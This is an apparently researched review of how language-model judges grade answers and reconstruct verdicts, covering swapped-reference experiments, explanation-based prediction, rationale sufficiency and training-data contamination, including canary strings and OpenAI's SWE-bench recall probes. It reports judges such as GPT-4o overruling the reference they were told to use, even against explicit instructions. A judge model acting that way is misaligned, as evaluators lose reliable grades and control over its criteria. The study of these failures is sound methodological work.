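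So "overruling the reference" covers at least two habits, and the accuracy gap doesn't distinguish between them.

### Is prior knowledge the cause?

The experimenters conclude that the judges rely too much on what they learned in training. Their best evidence is a third kind of swap, for which they collected the questions each judge had answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, the original reference for a "word that means separation of church and state" was "separationism", and GPT-4o's own answer was "secularism". The gap nearly vanished with these swaps, so a changed reference does little harm when it matches the judge's own answer.

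This result is somewhat weaker than it looks. Here the *original* reference contradicts the judge, so a judge that always followed its own answer would do better with the swapped reference, and the gap would be clearly negative. A gap near zero suggests that the judges weren't very confident in their answers, which would make sense for questions they had mostly got wrong. The SciQ samples were also small, between 20 and 110 questions per judge.

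Other comparisons also suggest that the gap is larger when the judge has stronger beliefs about the answer. When the correct answer was a person, swapping in a famous name (Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*) produced a larger gap than swapping in an obscure one, presumably because a judge is surer that a celebrity is the wrong answer. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a judge probably has weaker beliefs, than for facts that never change.

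The gap tracks GPT-4o's own knowledge less closely across datasets. Its own answers agreed with the original references on about 90% of the SciQ questions, 67% of NQ-Open, 65% of PopQA and 56% of FreshQA, and its gaps under random swaps were 48.7, 37.3, 27.1 and 32.8 points, respectively. SciQ, where agreement was highest, has the largest gap, but FreshQA has a larger gap than PopQA despite lower agreement.

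Knowledge also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge. GPT-5 disagreed with 100 of the original SciQ references and GPT-4o with 96, yet GPT-5's gap was only 2.3 points. Every judge had rejected the plausible swaps when asked about them directly, but these swaps did far less damage than the random ones. A judge must disagree with a reference to overrule it, but whether it then does so depends on the model and on how absurd the reference looks.

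### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to stick to the reference. The experimenters tried this and three other changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy gap in points, so lower is better:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
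| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned answers | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it should not use outside knowledge. This narrowed the gap in every setting, but about 70% of the gap remained on SciQ random swaps. The worked examples mostly did not help.

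Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. For random swaps, it increased the gap greatly on SciQ and slightly on NQ-Open and FreshQA, but reduced it on PopQA. The researchers suggest that reasoning strengthens the judge's reliance on its own beliefs when the conflict is large. The PopQA result doesn't fit that explanation well, unless GPT-4o was less sure of the answers there.

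The experimenters also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases that it had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly when it reasoned first. In all 50, it explicitly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate had repeated the error and that the answer should have been Shere Khan, so it marked the candidate incorrect. Because the experimenters picked only cases where reasoning had led to a wrong grade, the examples illustrate how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

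Reasoning learned in training may work differently from reasoning requested in a prompt. The thinking variant of Qwen-3-30B had a much smaller gap than the ordinary version. For Qwen-3-4B, however, thinking lowered the SciQ gap only from 44.3 to 40.0 points. The average hardly changed because the ordinary version rejected nearly everything, while the thinking version accepted nearly everything.

The gap also depends on the wording of the grading prompt. With a different published template from 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ random swaps was 74.3 points. Someone who measured a judge's adherence with one prompt and ran the real test with another could be badly misled.

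### Should a judge accept an absurd reference?

GPT-4o's behavior was arguably sensible. If an answer key named Bing Russell as the enemy of Mowgli, a human examiner would suspect a clerical error and might well refuse to apply it. The experimenters reply that they needed artificial references to create a controlled conflict, and that a judge's job is to grade against the reference it receives, even if its own answer differs.

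The reply is convincing about instructions. The prompt that forbade outside knowledge made clear how the judge should treat a strange reference answer, and GPT-4o still had a gap of 34.1 points. The reply is less convincing about ordinary grading, where answer keys are rarely absurd. Plausible swaps are closer to ordinary grading, and with the standard prompt GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 13.0 points on them, except on SciQ.

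Overruling appears to be uncommon in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 grades given by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The check found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was right under another reading of an ambiguous question. Thirty grades are too few to estimate the rate of overruling, but enough to rule out one as high as the SciQ figures.

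Judges can also defer too much to the reference, and one that never overruled it would repeat every mistake in the answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators judged factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. *Curse of Knowledge*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, studies a similar problem, how guidance and supplied knowledge bias a judge's evaluations.

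This defence of overruling doesn't apply to verdict reconstruction, where the judge has to name the system's verdict even if that verdict is wrong.

### Newer models and longer texts

The thirteen judges date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5's gap is small, so the problem may be going away. Two studies with newer models have tested parts of the question. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) cites the swapped-reference experiment and uses judges that include Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These judges accepted exact copies of the reference 94–100% of the time. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six judges gave high ratings to 73.3% of known-correct answers when they had no answer key, and to 97.5% when they had one. So judges do use a reference, but both studies took theirs from the benchmark's own answers, as in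 the first row of the Mowgli table, and neither swapped in a false one.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) created real conflicts by first identifying what a model consistently believed, then giving it a passage that contradicted that belief and telling it to answer from the passage alone. Every model tested did worse than when the passage agreed with its beliefs. GPT-5.2, a newer model than any of the thirteen judges, had the largest drop, about 31 points when the passage was implausible. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, a plausible contradictory passage reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. So GPT-5.2 has difficulty keeping its memory and the text separate even when told which to use, which a simple preference for memory would not explain.

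Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a grader on 50 answers. Its agreement with a human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.90 between human annotators. In one disagreement, GPT-4o marked an answer incorrect because its advice was harmful, although the answer faithfully repeated a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache.

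A more encouraging result comes from medicine, on a task closer to verdict reconstruction than grading is. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and abstracts of 250 published cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. He then edited the abstracts to reverse the reported outcome, changing as little else as possible. The models followed the edited text with 96–99% accuracy. Accuracy was still 95–99% when he added the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that might remind a model of the real trial.

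Windisch also tested the models without the abstract. They were right 79–88% of the time from the title alone and 63–67% from the DOI alone, compared with 58.4% for always answering "positive". Some of the success with titles may come from memory of well-known trials, and some from titles that hint at the result. Either way, the models had a fairly strong prior on many trials, but their answers nearly always followed the abstract when it contradicted that prior.

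Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of model can't explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. The difference between their texts may matter more. A cancer trial could easily have turned out either way, and the edited abstracts stated the false result in both the results and the conclusions. Sun and colleagues' implausible passages contradicted common sense, as did the random swaps on SciQ.

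### What carries over to a judge reading a rationale

The swapped-reference experiment makes it plausible that a judge can understand a clear rationale for an unexpected verdict and still overrule it in favor of the expected one. A low score on disagreement items is therefore weak evidence that the rationales are unclear. To check, an experimenter can replace some of the rationales with a single sentence that only states the unexpected verdict. If the judge still names the expected verdict, the problem is in the judge or its prompt.

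The effect is probably a different size in verdict reconstruction. A grader decides whether an answer deserves credit, which encourages it to consider what is true, while a reconstruction judge only has to report what someone else decided, even if it disagrees. The judge also has to name a verdict, so it can't reject everything as GPT-4o tended to. Windisch's models did very well on a similar task, but they had an explicit statement of the outcome to rely on. A rationale with its verdict masked leaves the judge more room to fill in its own answer.

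A rationale also contains arguments, while a reference is usually a word or two. When Sun and colleagues added explanations of why a passage contradicted the models' beliefs, the models relied on the passage more. Repeating the passage to the same length worked about as well or better. Long rationales might therefore score higher partly because of their length, so it would be worth comparing rationales of similar length.

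The experiment also doesn't show how a judge would treat a gold label it had memorised. A model can learn that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy from thousands of web pages without ever having seen NQ-Open. The questions are public, so the judges may have seen some of them in training, but the experiment didn't test for this, and general knowledge is enough to explain the results. A forum verdict is different, because hardly anything outside the thread would tell a model how the vote on the lamp went. A judge with no memory of the thread may have only a weak opinion of the case, and the results for fast-changing facts suggest that it would then follow the rationale. If it does remember the vote, it might hold to that as firmly as GPT-4o held to school science, or the memory might be too faint to matter. Testing this would require two equally difficult sets of cases, one that the judge has seen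 in training and one that it hasn't, with a rationale in each case for the verdict the judge wouldn't expect.

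## Explanations that do carry the verdict: self-explanations and judge rationales

Explanations gave little help to the simulators of Poché and colleagues, but they did help readers in other experiments. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested explanations from 18 language models, and each model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. In two studies of written rationales, readers also recovered verdicts that were wrong, which they could not have done by supplying the gold label.

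### Predicting a verdict on a similar case

Like the tests of Hase and Potts, the 18-model experiment uses pairs of related cases. One model gives one of two possible verdicts on the first case and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's verdict on the other case. It guesses twice, once after seeing both cases and the first verdict, and again after also seeing the explanation.

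The explanation therefore belongs to a neighbouring case with slightly different facts, which makes the task harder than verdict reconstruction.

The experimenters took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven public datasets. Three are medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). The others cover employees who may leave their company, incomes in the 1994 US census, bank customers who may open a deposit account, and Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Six datasets are tables, so the experimenters turned each row into a short description, such as a man between 40 and 50 with normal cholesterol and blood pressure. The two cases in each pair were real rows that differed in at most two features.

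The models under test ranged from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The instructions to the five predictors described the model under test as an analyst whose reasoning might differ from their own beliefs, and told them to predict the analyst's decision.

### The normalised gain

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the experimenters divide the reconstruction gain, A − B, by the largest gain possible:

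Normalised gain = (A − B) / (1 − B)

For Qwen3-32B, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%. They gained 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so they made 35.6% fewer wrong predictions (the normalised gain).

Across the 18 models, the absolute gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even a perfect reader would not reach 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. The experimenters estimated that Qwen3-32B's normalised gain could reach at most 77.8%, so its explanations achieved nearly half of the possible gain.

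The results ranged from 42.8% on the diabetes cases to 6.0% on Moral Machines. In one Moral Machines dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between crashing into a barrier, which would kill four men in the car, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A predictor that relied on either model's explanation would have guessed wrong.

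In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, which is a little strong, since its definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right beforehand.

Some predictors also gained much more than others. The last column of this table follows from the two accuracies:

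| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

The two predictors with the best initial guesses gained the least, even after normalisation. The comparison is rough, because these two made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others. But it fits what Poché and colleagues found on GoEmotions, where explanations helped most when the simulator couldn't already do the task. The size of the gain depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so gains measured with different judges aren't directly comparable.

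### How much of the gain comes from the model's own reasons

An explanation might help predictors without revealing anything about how the model decides. Without one, they were too ready to assume that a changed detail would change the verdict. In pairs where the model gave the same verdict twice, they predicted a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. Perhaps several paragraphs in favour of "yes" simply make a second "yes" seem more likely, in which case any persuasive explanation would have the same effect.

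The experimenters tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same verdict. They limited the main comparison to the three strongest models in each family:

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
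| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the paper takes this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks. The difference is real but small. The paper reports it in points of normalised gain, and in plain accuracy it is roughly half a point to a little over one point.

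For verdict reconstruction, the more important result is that about 90% of the gain remained after the replacement. The predictors learned a good deal from the text, but most of it was what any capable model would have written to support the same verdict. This is expected if a rationale can be sufficient without describing how the system reached its decision.

The remaining 10% can still decide individual cases. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, while Sonnet 4.5 pointed to her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about both models when they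 read each model's own explanation, and wrong about both when the experimenters swapped the explanations.

A predictor could not have produced this result by remembering the gold label. The dataset records only one outcome for the second employee, and the two models gave opposite verdicts, so a predictor that recalled the outcome would have gotten only one model's verdict right.

By the same reasoning, a reconstruction test can use items on which two systems gave opposite verdicts in a yes-or-no task, showing the judge the two rationales on separate occasions. A judge that ignores the rationales will match one verdict and miss the other, so its expected score is exactly 50%, whether its answer comes from memory, from solving the item or from habit. Ordinary disagreement items don't guarantee this 50% baseline, because the judge may share the system's errors.

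The Qwen 3 models produced both a chain of thought and an explanation written for the user. The explanations led to larger gains, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The experimenters suggest that the explanations were better because the prompt asked the models to name the important factors, and because the relevant parts of a long chain of thought are harder to find.

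### Could the predictors have remembered the datasets?

The datasets are good candidates for contamination. The three medical ones date from 1988 and 1989 and the census data from 1996, and all seven are popular in research. The paper reports no test of whether the predictors had memorised them.

Some explanations give evidence that the model recognised the dataset. The experimenters searched more than 145,000 explanations for signs that a model knew it was in an artificial scenario, and found six clear examples. In four of them, Gemini 3 Pro identified the diabetes questions as coming from the Pima dataset, a well-known set of medical records of Pima women in the American Southwest. The search would have missed any model that recognised a dataset without mentioning it.

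However, this is weak evidence of memorised labels. The prompt described each patient as a woman of Pima heritage, so anyone who knew the dataset could have guessed the source. Knowing the source also doesn't imply remembering whether a particular woman had diabetes.

The experimenters prepared the data in a way that should have made such memories hard to use. They replaced exact numbers with ranges, so a blood pressure reading became "normal blood pressure", then removed duplicates and rewrote the rows as sentences. A model that had memorised a row of numbers from the original file would have had little to match it against.

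The models' accuracy also argues against widespread recall. Four of the five predictors were among the 18 models under test, and as test subjects they had to answer the medical questions themselves. The table shows how often their answers matched the gold labels, with Gemini 3 Pro added for comparison:

| Model | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.4% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
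| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.2% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.3% | 51.9% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.4% | 47.7% | 33.5% |

A model that remembered most of the labels would have done far better, but these figures don't exclude partial memory. A model that remembered 30% of the labels and guessed the rest would score 65%, about what Gemini 3 Flash scored on diabetes. But medical knowledge could explain the same score without any memory of the patients.

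Remembered labels would also have been a poor guide to the verdicts, because the models were often wrong. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the gold labels only 49.5% of the time on average across the six datasets that have them. A predictor that remembered every gold label would therefore have matched about half of Gemma's verdicts on those datasets. Across all seven datasets, the actual predictors matched 71.0% without explanations and 81.1% with them.

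Moral Machines has no gold labels, and the experimenters generated its scenarios with a program. The larger gains on the other datasets don't show that the predictors remembered those datasets, because a predictor that remembers an answer can use it in both rounds, with or without the explanation. Memory would be more likely to reduce the gain than to increase it.

### When a predictor stops reading

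If a predictor always answers some items from memory, subtracting the no-explanation baseline removes the points memory earned on them. A positive gain still shows that the predictor used the explanations on the other items.

The subtraction can't show what the predictor would have learned from the explanations that it ignored. Take a predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% when it reads every explanation. Now let it remember the labels of 40% of the items and stop reading on those. The result depends on how often the remembered labels match the system's verdicts:

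| Items answered from memory | Remembered labels that match the verdict | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 33% |
| 40% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 6 points | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 66% | 72% | 6 points | 18% |

In both cases with memory, the gain falls from 10 points to 6 because the predictor reads only 60% of the explanations. If the system's verdicts are always right, normalisation corrects for this, because the remembered items contribute no errors and so add nothing to either the possible or the actual improvement. If the system is often wrong, the predictor makes errors on remembered items and doesn't read the explanations that could correct them, so the normalised gain is too low.

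To write this generally, let m be the proportion of items answered from memory and q the proportion of those on which the remembered label matches the verdict. Let a and b be the predictor's accuracy on the other items, with and without the explanation. Then

Normalised gain = (1 − m)(a − b) / [m(1 − q) + (1 − m)(1 − b)]

With q = 1 this reduces to (a − b)/(1 − b), the value for a predictor that reads everything. With a lower q, the result shrinks as m grows. The verdicts in the 18-model experiment were often wrong, so if its predictors remembered some labels, its normalised gains are probably underestimates.

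Memorization could still inflate a gain if the explanation triggers recall that the bare description did not, for example by naming the Pima dataset. The risk is small when the predictor is given the full case in both rounds, but much larger when the judge is given only the rationale and the baseline also omits the item.

The standard baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes the model's verdict on the first case, which may reveal a habit. In an appendix, the experimenters used the six Qwen 3 models as test subjects and three of the predictors to try a baseline in which the predictor saw only the case whose verdict it had to guess. This baseline is close to the no-rationale baseline of a reconstruction test that shows the judge the item.

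Seeing the first case with its verdict and explanation improved predictions for all six models. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the smallest gain under the standard baseline, had the largest gain in this comparison. It gave nearly the same verdict to every case in a dataset, which a predictor would be unlikely to expect but could learn from one example. Much of the larger gain therefore came from seeing the verdict rather than the explanation. If a reconstruction judge sees earlier verdicts by the same system, the baseline should include them too.

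### Wrong verdicts that readers recovered

Mikhailov and colleagues also gave the rationales from their human reading test to an entailment model, which checks whether one text implies another. These are the results for verdicts that differed from the human label:

| Reader | Named the model's wrong verdict | Named the correct verdict | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Entailment model | 70% | 14% | 16% |

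Wrong verdicts are the informative ones, as in the example with 1,000 items, because following the rationale and supplying the gold label lead to different answers. The table counts these two behaviors in separate columns. If the verdicts were right, both behaviors would give the same answer and fall in one column, so a score of 89% could reflect any mixture of them.

The readers couldn't have matched the wrong verdicts by repeating the model's mistake either, because they never saw the instruction or the two responses the model compared. The result is therefore better evidence that the text carries the verdict than a high score from a judge that sees the whole item.

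Letting readers answer "can't tell" also helps. When a test offers only two verdicts, a reader who doesn't name the system's wrong verdict must name the gold label, so confusion looks the same as memory. Most of the 11% in the last column were "can't tell" answers. Without that option, some readers would have chosen the correct verdict and seemed to have known it.

The human readers were reliable in other respects. Two people read 135 of the rationales independently and agreed on 92% of them. As a check on the method, the sample also included 75 human-written rationales, and the readers recovered the label from 99% of those.

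The label in this study comes from a single annotator, whose work a colleague or the project lead then reviewed. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may therefore be defensible, particularly on matters of taste such as which response sounds more natural. This matters for measuring verdict quality but hardly affects the reading test. That test only needs the gold label to differ from the verdict, so that we can tell when a reader has supplied the label instead.

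The entailment model's 14% probably comes from misreading some rationales, for instance those that praise both responses before choosing one. The model had no access to the responses, and Mikhailov and colleagues collected the labels themselves, so it is very unlikely to have memorized them. So if a language model acting as the judge named the gold label on 14% of the disagreement items, that alone would be no reason to suspect contamination, whereas a rate of 60% on the same rationales would be hard to explain as misreading.

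### A reader too simple to remember

The reader in *READER* is even simpler. The system under test is a detector with 1.5 billion parameters that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. It first writes a few sentences about the evidence, which might mention a personal voice and small stylistic quirks if it judges the passage human, or generic praise and mechanical transitions if it judges the passage AI-written.

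The reader is the logistic regression described earlier, a classifier that only assigns a weight to each number in BERT's summary of a rationale. In a second version, the researchers first removed the words "AI" and "human" where these stated the label. The accuracies were:

| Rationales | Original text | Label words removed |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 99.97% | 99.82% |
| Correct verdicts | 99.97% | 99.87% |
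| Wrong verdicts | 98.90% | 97.80% |

The detector is correct on 95.3% of the passages in its test set, so a reader that only repeated the gold labels would score 95.3% overall and zero on the wrong verdicts. The classifier recovered 97.8% of the wrong verdicts even without the label words, so it must have relied on the text of the rationales.

These figures are high partly because the task is easy. Every rationale contained an explicit statement in favour of its verdict, and removing two words leaves many others, such as "polished" or "colloquial", that also indicate the verdict. The researchers don't state whether they tested the classifier on rationales excluded from its training. If they didn't, its accuracy on new rationales could be lower.

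A reader like this avoids most of the memory problem. Its only input is the rationale, and a single set of weights has little room to store the answers to thousands of passages. BERT is also much older than the dataset, so its training data can't have included these labels. It has general knowledge of language, but it is unlikely to identify a passage from a description of its style and then retrieve its author.

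However, the classifier acquires its own prior from the rationales and verdicts it is trained on. In the forum example, if people who refuse to pay for damage are usually at fault, the classifier may learn to answer "at fault" whenever a rationale mentions a refusal to pay. It would do well on typical cases without using the rest of the argument. An experimenter can measure this effect by training a second classifier on the posts alone and comparing the two. Wrong verdicts also help here, because a classifier that relies only on typical outcomes will tend to miss unusual ones.

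The classifier may also learn signals that mean nothing to a human reader. If a system happened to begin its reasons with "First" for one verdict and "To start with" for the other, the classifier could score 100% without using any of the reasons. An entailment model is safer here because it tests whether the text implies a verdict and doesn't depend on one system's habits. Its score is lower but closer to what the experimenter wants to know.

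Simple readers are therefore most useful alongside a language model that reads the same rationales. Rationales for wrong verdicts may be less clear than others. With the label words removed, the classifier was 2.1 points less accurate on them, a drop that could occur without any memorization. If the language model's accuracy fell by 40 points on the same texts, the rationales could not be the main cause, and the experimenter would have reason to suspect the judge was giving its own answer or a remembered one.

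The comparison is informative only when the simple reader does well. If it does badly, the rationales may still be clear to someone who can follow an argument. The entailment model missed many verdicts that people recovered easily, and it agreed with them on only 72% of the 390 rationales. For rationales that reach their verdict in several steps, human readers who have never seen the items are a better standard, though more expensive.

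## Has the judge seen the items? Canary strings and recalled answers

A judge can remember a case's gold label only if the case, or a copy of it, was in its training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so an experimenter usually has to test the finished model. The simplest test is to look for a marker that a dataset's creators put in their files for this purpose.

### The BIG-bench canary

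The task files of BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tasks for language models, contain a long hexadecimal code called a canary string. Developers are meant to discard every document that contains the code before they train a model.

Testers can also use the string to check whether the filtering worked, by asking the model for the BIG-bench canary with web search turned off. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a model that guessed would get the first ten digits right only about once in a trillion attempts. A model that recites the whole string must have learned it from a text.

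Other benchmarks also include canary strings. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many of them used a longer string that contained the BIG-bench one, so that a filter for only the original would catch their files too. Bloggers also added the BIG-bench string to posts about AI evaluation. Sharing the string makes filtering easier but the check less specific, because a model that recites the shared part could have learned it from any of these sources.

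The post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models in which the string turned up, and adds two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) also cites OpenAI's own 2023 report as acknowledging that BIG-bench leaked into GPT-4's training data. Results for these models don't carry over to newer ones, whose developers may have filtered differently.

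### Why filters let the string through

Dave Orr, who says he has direct knowledge of Gemini, wrote in reply to the post that Google searches its training data for the benchmark questions and removes the documents that contain them, with or without a canary. Google doesn't filter on the canary string. Orr considers searching for the questions stricter, although he would do both if it were up to him.

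The post argues that Google's approach is weaker because it would miss benchmarks that nobody thought to include, and perhaps a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a benchmark question on hummingbirds. Orr replied that Google's method should catch the hummingbird question. He is probably right if the ornithologists quote the question. If they only discuss the answer, a search for the question may miss the discussion, but a canary filter would miss it too, because ornithologists have no reason to add a canary to their conversation.

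Claude Opus 4.5 is a stranger case, because its developer did filter on the string. Anthropic describes three filters in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release:

- It removed documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from an evaluation.
- It removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with an evaluation. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes.)
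- It removed documents, or whole collections of related documents, that contained the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center.

The system card doesn't discuss how Opus 4.5 learned the string, but it acknowledges that some evaluation documents got past all three filters and that unusual formatting can prevent the filters from catching a document.

Even filters that work as intended can miss the threads that verdict reconstruction items come from. If someone turns forum posts into a dataset and adds a canary, a developer can remove the dataset. But the original thread about the broken lamp has no canary, because the people who wrote it didn't know it would become a test item. It contains only one case, so it can't reach the threshold of five question-and-answer pairs. A long discussion below the post might also keep the overlap under 40%, in which case the thread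 and its vote would stay in the training data.

### What a recited string implies

If a model recites the canary string, at least one document containing it was in the training data. That document may have been a task file, but *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* points out that the string also appears in posts. Reciting the string therefore doesn't show that the model learned a particular item, let alone its gold label.

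A model that can recite a benchmark's canary string may not remember the benchmark's items. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training for conversation, could recite the BIG-bench string. The model also perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic. Testers could not have identified those four tasks from the string alone. Because the model recalled code, it may not have known the answers to individual items even in those tasks.

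A model that doesn't recite the canary string may still have been trained on the benchmark items. The string may have appeared too rarely in training for the model to memorise it, or the model may refuse to repeat it. The developer may also have removed every file containing the string but kept copies of the items without it, and the model could still learn the answers from those copies.

### A correct answer after incorrect working

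A better sign of memory is an answer that the model's reasoning does not support. The system card includes an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants must find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and give the sum of the numerator and denominator.

Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. This left 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. In the last line, however, the model wrote that they added up to 237, which is the correct answer. (The right fraction, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128.)

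Anthropic reads this as a sign of memorisation. The model could have worked out 109/128 without writing it down, so the transcript alone doesn't prove that it remembered the answer. But Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, which makes memory the more likely explanation.

A judge could be asked to reconstruct the answer from this working, with the final number removed. As with GPT-5-mini's mismatched rationale, the judge will match the system's answer only if it remembers the answer instead of following the text. If the system and the judge have both memorised the answer, the judge's success makes the rationale look sufficient even though it leads to a different answer. Disagreement items cannot expose this, because the system's answer equals the gold label. A no-rationale baseline that shows the question can expose it,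 because the judge would also answer 237 there and the gain from adding the rationale would be zero.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A recall probe prompts a model directly for an item or its answer. The most elaborate published example is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model sees a report or request, along with the code from before the developers resolved it, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The developers' own change, called the gold patch, is public.

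OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was in the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that this parameter had perhaps appeared around Django 4.1. It could have learned that from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the knowledge still helped with the hidden tests.

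The researchers then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which OpenAI chose in order to leave out reasoning models. The procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the problem's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It had up to 15 turns with the target model. It could change its questions and the general instructions, and could write the first words of the target's reply (a technique called prefilling).
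3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the problem the target had produced, and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

The fourth step matters because the questioner knows the answer and could easily include part of it in a hint. The published examples differ in how much help the target received:

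| Target model | Information in the prompt | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Problem ID and part of the description | The gold patch's new condition, in a different position |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Problem ID and topic | The file, the function, a comment and four lines of code that the patch removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Problem ID | The complete patch with line numbers, and an approximate description |

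The Gemini result is the most convincing. Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and the gold patch prevents this by changing the end of two search patterns. The ID contains only the word "django" and a number, with no hint about usernames, but Gemini still gave both patterns and the right line numbers.

The GPT-5.2 result is weaker than OpenAI's description of it as the exact gold patch suggests. The hint was that the login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and GPT-5.2 proposed stopping early if the username or the password was missing. The gold patch has the same condition, but only after Django has looked for the username under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2 put the check first, which would turn away users whose name arrives in that field. The hint didn't mention the password, but an experienced programmer might have added that check without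 having seen the patch.

Opus 4.5 recalled lines that the patch deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. It could have learned them from any older copy of the library. A model attempting the problem is also given the old code, so remembering these lines would hardly help.

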